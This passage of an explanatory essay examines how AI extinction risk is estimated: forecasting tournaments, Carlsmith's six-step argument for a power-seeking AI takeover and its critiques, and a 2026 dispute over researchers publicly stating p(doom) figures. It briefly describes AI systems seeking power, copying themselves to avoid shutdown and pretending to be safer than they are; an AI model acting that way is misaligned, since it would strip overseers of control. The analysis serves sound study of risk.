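| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
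| Death of over 10% of people | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of over 10% of people | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Only about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered these questions. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters. People sometimes confuse these figures with those for AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave 6 and 1 per cent as the answers for AI in Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

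The medians don't show how widely individual estimates varied. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will embarrass them. In support, the article reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They might also have given those forecasts because they sincerely believed the danger would come later, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

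Several participants blamed the format. They debated in comment threads with a dozen people, most of them anonymous. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by the time it came.

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of extinction. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. Hadshar thinks this might justify giving the low figures more weight, but also offers a reason for doubt. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them had been talking to for years, and did no better than the experts at predicting experts. The most worried participants overestimated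 how worried others were, but someone who had correctly seen a danger that most people had missed could easily misjudge others' opinions in the same way.

### Sceptics and the concerned

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out whether more time and better conversation would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, wrote and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

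The sceptics began with a median estimate of 0.10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended with 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, partly for reasons unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the growing political and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

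The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a chance of about 1 per cent and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. By the rules of probability, today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later, weighted by their chances. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent must therefore hold, if METR finds no such thing, an estimate of

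(0.12 − 0.01 × 1) / 0.99 = 0.11 per cent.

She would change her estimate a lot if the finding were made, but she does not expect it, so she expects her estimate to change little by 2030. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to this question would close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to generate 75 more questions of this kind.

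Much of the disagreement was about which reference class to use. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many other large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are accurate, but counting past cases does not show which more closely resembles the arrival of advanced AI.

The two sides' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. Some of this agreement comes from the broader definition, but the sceptics clearly thought AI could do serious harm, and one of them wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

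### The same question in percentages and in odds

The institute also asked 912 college graduates the tournament's questions. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers gave people from the same sample ten reference probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI extinction. The median for extinction was 750,000 times lower than when people answered in percentages.

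The experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't show which change moved the answers or whether the lower answers are better. A list that mentions lightning and presidents may pull answers down just as a percentage scale pulls them up. The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043 per cent, or about 1 in 23,000. That is about 650 times the public's estimate for all causes combined when they answered in odds.

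A person who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance on one form and a 1 in 15 million chance on another has violated the rules of probability far more seriously than the woman with the two horses. The most likely explanation is that most people have no settled degree of belief about extinction, and come up with one that depends on how the question is asked.

The same might be true of specialists. A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used to handling probabilities. A reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be very large. An effect of that size would lower the experts' 3 per cent to about 1 in 20,000. Karger conceded in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability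 domains".

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. They gave the following probabilities to what later happened.

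| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, with an average of 24.6 per cent against the superforecasters' 9.7. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would show that the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four results depend on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2 to 1, or at most 4 to 1.

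On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Experts had expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon capture, and the experts were again further off. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast change in their own field, and AI happened to change fast.

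Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. Individual participants did not beat a simple forecast that nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat the extended trend.

Later forecasts of AI have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected models to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7 per cent. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and 12.6 points too low on a test of using a computer. The survey looked only about a year ahead, which may partly explain why its forecasts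 were more accurate than those from 2022.

The tournament's next batch of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also launched a standing panel to collect more forecasts about AI. The panel started with 339 experts, who answer new questions roughly every month.

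### Does short-run accuracy carry over to extinction?

Superforecasters earned their name in the American government's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions in that tournament had an answer within a year, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable forecast lay between 10 and 90 per cent. The extinction question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a horizon of 78 years, and the superforecasters' median answer was well below 1 per cent.

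With enough separate events, one could test whether those given a probability of 0.38 per cent happen about that often. If the true rate were 3 per cent, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of 100 independent events happened. Extinction is a single event, though, and even waiting until 2100 would hardly help. The superforecasters put the chance that humanity will be alive then at 99.62 per cent and the experts put it at 97 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 1.03 to 1.

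The institute also tested whether the participants who did best on the 38 resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the rest. It found no significant correlation for AI or any other risk. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because there were only 38 questions and participants' scores were close together. But neither side can now say that the more accurate forecasters agree with it.

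Short-run scores may also reward forecasters for assuming that the world will stay much as it is, which is the wrong habit for estimating existential risk. Many of the 38 questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who assume little change will do well on such questions but badly on the rare occasions when the world changes quickly, as they did on AI. An existential catastrophe would be an extreme case of rapid change.

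Recent forecasting results from AI systems provide another test. In the first third of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared 173 bots with its best human forecasters on 297 questions, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the difference in scores could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from 2026, reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few top superforecasters are no longer confident they can beat the bots.

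Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, disagrees. It argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far mostly have short horizons and plenty of data, which favors machines, while the longer and harder ones are still open. The company has a commercial interest in defending superforecasters, but its objection is reasonable. The same objection applies to using superforecasters' own record to judge their forecasts for 2100.

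The language models Kauk questioned gave a median of 10 per cent, about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Kauk's question had no time limit and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and because the best forecasting bots use search and other tools that a plain model lacks. Still, forecasters with similar records on short-term questions can evidently give very different answers about extinction.

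### What the surprise about AI implies for the risk

The forecasters' mistake about AI progress seems to call for higher estimates of extinction, since AI cannot take over before it is capable enough. How much higher can be estimated from a follow-up question, in which the institute asked participants for the probability of extinction if AGI (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrived by 2070. The median for 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 per cent to 6 per cent among the AI experts.

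If progress since 2022 convinced everyone that AGI would certainly arrive by 2070, the superforecasters should, by their own answers, multiply their estimate by about four and the experts by three. The experts' estimate would then be six times the superforecasters' instead of nine, but the difference would grow from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. The superforecasters' new estimate would still be below the experts' original one. So the superforecasters' expectation of slower AI progress explains only a small part of the disagreement.

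The correction may need to be larger if AGI comes long before 2070, because more years would remain before 2100 for something to go wrong. When the institute moved the end date to 2200, the superforecasters' median rose to 3 per cent. If AGI arrived around 2030, 70 years would remain before 2100, which by the superforecasters' own reasoning suggests an estimate between 1 and 3 per cent. Faster progress also leaves less time to make the systems safe.

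AI progress can also lower the risk estimate. The concerned participants in the 2023 project said they would worry less if models grew much more capable by 2030 without showing the dangerous abilities that METR tests for. Rapid progress would then have made AGI more likely but the theory of how it goes wrong less convincing. The total risk would rise or fall depending on which effect was stronger.

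Many sceptics, though, based their low estimates mainly on something other than the speed of progress on benchmarks. The sceptics in that project gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work, slightly more than the concerned group did. They kept their estimate of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent because they expected a very long delay between such systems and AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median date for that displacement was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. They also doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone, including people in remote places. A gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about either belief, and judging them requires examining each step from a capable system to a catastrophe.

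## Carlsmith's calculation: multiplying the steps to an AI takeover

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to work out a p(doom) step by step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the path to an AI takeover into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He got about a 5 per cent chance of such a takeover by 2070.

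Carlsmith begins by arguing that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that makes plans could achieve more of its goal with more money, more computers and less interference from people. If that goal conflicts with what people want, the system may try to take control from them. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people.

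| By 2070 | Probability, given the lines above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
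| Such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the 65 per cent for feasibility from forecasts of AI progress that he did not defend in the report. He was not certain about the incentives because collections of specialised systems, none of which plans, might do most of the work people want done. He found the difficulty of building safe systems harder to judge. Tests should expose many faults in advance, and companies fear lawsuits, but a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or a company might use a system it doubts is safe because its competitors are doing the same.

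He also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, though he doubted that every developer would heed them. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he saw a very big difference between that much damage and all of humanity losing control. He had not thought much about the last premise.

Small changes in these judgements make a large difference. If every premise is ten points lower, the product is

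0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 1.6 per cent.

If every premise is ten points higher, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, it is

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1 = 12.7 per cent.

Few people could confidently say whether 40 or 50 per cent is the better figure for any of these steps, yet the two results differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results ranging from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

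In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress can't explain the whole change, because even if he had become certain that people could build APS systems and would have strong incentives to do so, his original figures for the other four premises would multiply to only 9.9 per cent. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later step, or about routes to disaster outside the argument. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

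### Other people's figures for the same steps

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen reviewers for their own probabilities. Their overall estimates differed by a factor of almost four million, from 0.00002 per cent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares of MIRI).

Thorstad gave a 75 per cent chance that people could build APS systems by 2070, which was higher than Carlsmith's estimate. But he wanted a better argument that systems with many different goals would seek power. He gave a 0.1 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and a 0.5 per cent chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment.

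Another philosopher, David Wallace, reached a fairly low total of 2 per cent for a different reason. He gave APS systems only a 10 per cent chance of being feasible by 2070, but thought that high-impact failures would probably end in disempowerment. A survey that asked only for p(doom) would have counted both men as sceptics. But if APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 17 per cent, while Thorstad's estimate would barely change.

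### Whether multiplying makes the answer too small

The most common objection to the method predates Carlsmith's report. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made it in 2016 in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He criticised the statistician Nate Silver for giving Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and given him a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent, and Trump won the nomination.

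Yudkowsky argued that people tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps. For example, if six steps each have a 95 per cent chance, the chance of all six is 74 per cent. A cautious forecaster who never gives a step more than 80 per cent will put the chance of all six at 26 per cent. Splitting each step into two smaller ones does not change the true chance, but her estimate falls to 7 per cent because she now multiplies twelve steps at 80 per cent each.

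Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. He said he was worried about the effect of multiplying stages.

Carlsmith knew of the objection and replied that a short argument can hide how many things must happen. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. This result only weakly supports his original estimate, because he had grown used to thinking in six steps and tried to make the two versions agree. The shorter version should give a slightly higher figure, because it doesn't require strong incentives and so covers more cases.

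Silver's mistake also does not show that direct estimates are better. A reader who had participated in the Good Judgment Project replied to Yudkowsky that the top forecasters there multiplied the probabilities of steps all the time. Researchers have rarely tested this method against direct estimates for chains of yes-or-no events.

Critics also point out that the steps depend on one another. This would be a serious mistake in a fault tree that treated the failures as independent, but Carlsmith asks for the probability of each step *given* that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying such probabilities is correct whether or not the steps are connected. The difficulty is in imagining the earlier steps vividly enough. Suppose there is an even chance that the world's governments and companies are careless or careful. If they are careless, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80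 per cent chance, and if they are careful, 20 per cent. Each step looks like an even bet, and multiplying three even bets gives 12.5 per cent. The right answer is

(0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 26 per cent.

If the first step happens, the world is probably a careless one, so the chance of the second step is 68 per cent and, if that happens too, the chance of the third is 76 per cent. Someone who still assigns 50 per cent to each step is ignoring the evidence from the earlier ones.

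Soares objected that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for people to lose control, when one could equally list what must go right for them to keep it. If survival needed six successes, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of disaster would be 74 per cent. A forecaster reluctant to give extreme probabilities could therefore be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic, depending on which list she was given. Carlsmith's appendix includes positive versions of the argument, but they list ways to avoid disaster, any one of which is enough, so the arithmetic is the same.

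The product leaves out other possible disasters. People might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or less capable systems might seek power. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases and called estimates based on his premises lower bounds. But if his six probabilities are too high, the real risk could be below 5 per cent even with these cases included. He also left out people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so his figure covers less than the survey question about extinction or disempowerment from AI.

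### Bates on uncertain inputs

Informed people disagree so much about each step that perhaps the calculation should include their disagreement. Alex Bates tried this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 prize competition. He surveyed 42 people from websites where people regularly discuss AI risk, using a list of steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Bates's list took the invention of artificial general intelligence as given, and it separated out-of-control systems from systems that people told to do harm.

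A computer then picked one person's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second and so on, and multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times, and slightly more than half the results were below 3 per cent. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6 per cent, although multiplying the average answers had given 18.7 per cent.

Low results are common because a high answer can't offset a low one when probabilities are multiplied. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent give a product of 1.3 per cent. A sixth answer of 100 per cent would leave the product at 1.3 per cent, and any lower answer would reduce it.

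This is correct, and it supports Bates's claim that the risk is more likely than not to be low if one of these draws describes the real world. But it doesn't follow that people should act on the 1.6 per cent figure, which Bates got by averaging the results with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 30 per cent. The ordinary mean is about 15 per cent. The odds are 1 to 999 and 3 to 7, and their geometric mean, converted back into a probability, is only about 2 per cent. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety should use 15 per cent, because there is an even chance that the risk is 30 per cent. The geometric mean has a good record for pooling forecasters' opinions, but Bates treats his draws as worlds people might be living in, and the ordinary mean is the right way to average those.

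Mixing answers from different people also changes the result. If an optimist gives each of six steps 20 per cent and a pessimist gives each 90 per cent, multiplying each person's answers gives close to zero for the optimist and 53 per cent for the pessimist, with a mean of 27 per cent. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.8 per cent, because hardly any draw consists entirely of the pessimist's answers. But people who expect trouble at one step often expect it at the next, and they have a reason to. When a reader raised this problem, Bates recalculated the survey, keeping each person's answers together.

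| How the answers were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed from different people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same survey answers can therefore produce estimates from 1.6 to 17.3 per cent, and most of the difference comes from the choice of average. When asked directly for the overall risk, participants gave an average of 23.2 per cent. This is ten times the 2.3 per cent that Bates got by multiplying their estimates for the individual steps and using the same kind of average. The gap looks like strong evidence for Yudkowsky's objection that multiplying lowers estimates, although a few participants whose steps multiply to extremely small numbers could account for much of it.

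### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates such as Thorstad's have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, for example, one in a billion. Such a figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the chance that matters, one has to include the possibility that it isn't:

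P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term of the sum is one in a million. The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Their main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the chance of disaster from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a flaw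 in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it was, a problem Bostrom also raised about natural disasters. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but it relied on a new argument that could also be wrong.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Thorstad's reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 5 per cent, as Carlsmith first thought. The combined estimate is about 0.25 per cent, more than ten thousand times Thorstad's own. A 5 per cent chance that Carlsmith's reasoning is flawed would lower his estimate only from 5.1 to 4.9 per cent if the risk is zero when he is wrong, or raise it to 6.4 per cent if the risk is then 30 per cent. Ord and colleagues say that their correction hardly matters for a moderately high estimate such as 10 per cent.

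The correction applies to numbers taken directly from an argument. A person's degree of belief should already allow for the chance of being mistaken, and Carlsmith tried to include such doubts, including that his whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go". Using the formula also requires estimating the risk if the argument fails, which is the hardest part. The formula gives a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.00002 per cent, but the figure that replaces it is another judgement.

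### Scenarios and failure modes

Newer methods try to improve the list of things that could go wrong before anyone multiplies probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts can't give probabilities to AI disasters that nobody has imagined, just as nobody in 1950 had imagined the damage from CFCs. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise.

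Carpenter and colleagues model this on a request, made under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, for American insurers to each estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for probabilities, so that disasters with no precedent would still count towards the expected loss.

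The detail helps underwriters estimate damage, but it can mislead them about likelihood. Every added detail makes a scenario less probable and often more convincing, as with the named cause in the survey of AI researchers. Carpenter and colleagues want scenario writers and underwriters to work independently. That should help, because someone who wrote a gripping story is badly placed to judge how likely it is. They also expect underwriting to restrain pessimism, because people would have to assign low probabilities to implausible stories. But underwriters would have no more experience of extinction to draw on than Carlsmith's reviewers had.

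By contrast, Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). They ask, as engineers do, how each safeguard could fail, and they follow several kinds of danger separately, including systems with the wrong goals, people who misuse AI and companies that compete carelessly. In a typical sequence, a failure has serious effects, spreads, defeats attempts to stop it and destroys the means of recovery. Each step needs its own evidence, so proving that AI could cause a terrible accident does not prove that it could cause extinction.

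Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single multiplication for all these dangers because a factor that matters in one may be irrelevant in another. For example, a system that people misuse may need little autonomy. Humanity could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another, without the trillion-dollar failure in Carlsmith's list. This is a good reason to calculate the routes separately, but the numbers are still needed. Someone choosing between guarding against misuse and guarding against takeover has to know roughly which is more likely, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way to tell.

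### Where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree

Carlsmith's probabilities for each step are his own opinions, whereas Rasmussen's fault trees relied on data about pumps and valves that had failed often enough to count. Multiplying Carlsmith's opinions adds no evidence to them, but the steps are useful for comparing one person's reasons with another's. In 2023 Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, had a group of superforecasters estimate the probabilities of the same six premises.

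| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| Over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
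| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave 1 per cent when asked for the overall risk, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Multiplying medians doesn't have to give the same figure as the overall estimate, but the gap is another reason not to take the last line too literally.

The superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agree on the chance of a trillion-dollar failure, at roughly 10 and 14 per cent respectively. Governments and insurers could plan for a disaster of that size without settling the argument about extinction. The superforecasters expected APS systems to be more feasible, and safe ones harder to build, than Carlsmith did, but they were far more confident that people would recover from a failure. They also doubted that losing control for ever would be an existential catastrophe. That is partly an ethical question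 about how good a future run by AI systems could be, and a record of accurate forecasts is little help in answering it.

The probabilities assigned to each step also imply how each side's estimate would change if the earlier steps happened. If AI systems did seek power and cause a trillion dollars of damage, the risk of existential catastrophe would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 per cent, using Carlsmith's original figures, and 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 per cent, using the superforecasters' medians. Both estimates would have risen at least sevenfold, but they would still differ by a factor of 19.

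## The dispute over stating a personal probability of doom

Carlsmith published six probabilities with his reasons for each, and his readers were mostly specialists. In September 2026, a post on X gave a single figure with no calculation behind it. The post reached a very large audience and started an argument about whether anyone should state such numbers in public.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had moved from OpenAI only in July, according to TechSpot (2026). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally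 think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. GDN Online noted that he did not say how such a system would kill everyone.

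His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad. Benthall treats risk as the product of a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability, and argues that "AI" is far too vague a name for a hazard. This criticism is fair for the posts but less so for Carlsmith, who spent much of his report defining the systems he feared.

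Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Fortune (2026) counted it as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement about safety from the leading AI companies since 2023. This time, a senior researcher still at the company had backed the warning and given a numerical estimate of the risk.

### What the published figures refer to

For years, other well-known people had given similar or higher figures, but for different outcomes and often without a date. The examples below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Wright's *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026), Bove's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023), Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) and an interview summary by AI Impacts.

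| Person | Figure | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 2036 |
| Evan Hubinger, earlier | About 80% | Existential catastrophe | No date |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | No date |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover, with many or most people dead | No date |
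| Scott Alexander, blogger | 20–33% | Human extinction | No date |
| An anonymous alignment researcher | 25% | Human extinction | 2100 |
| The same researcher | 85% | Permanent disempowerment | 2100 |

Hubinger's two figures are compatible because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone or happen by 2036. In *My views on “doom”*, Christiano (2023) complained that people confuse dying with having a bad future, and thought there was a good chance of a bad future without extinction. Because of this distinction, a newspaper could truthfully report the anonymous researcher's p(doom) as either 25 or 85 per cent.

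The time span matters as much. A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year, and if that yearly chance never changed, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 54 per cent. Hubinger need not accept that figure, because the danger may be greatest in the few years when AI systems start to improve themselves, and much lower afterwards if people survive. Readers can't compare a figure for 2036 with the tournament experts' 3 per cent for 2100 unless they know how the forecaster spreads the risk over time.

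Some people give very wide ranges or no figure at all. Wright reports that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, moves between 5 and 50 per cent, and that Sam Altman, its present head, has never known how to give an exact number. Others are at the extremes. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun considers the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

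### False authority

Many replies to Hubinger objected to the number more than to the warning. Jake Gold, a software engineer, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave the percentage out.

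The data journalist Amanda Shendruk made the same point more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). She called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that readers have to trust the source because there is no method to trust. Gold and Shendruk are right about where the number comes from, and Hinton agrees. He told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability, evidently including himself, is making a wild guess.

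Gold's other argument, that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than a decade of professional experience, is weaker. Hinton has worked on neural networks since the 1970s and gives about the same figure as Hubinger. Long experience in computing also doesn't supply the missing past cases needed to calculate a probability.

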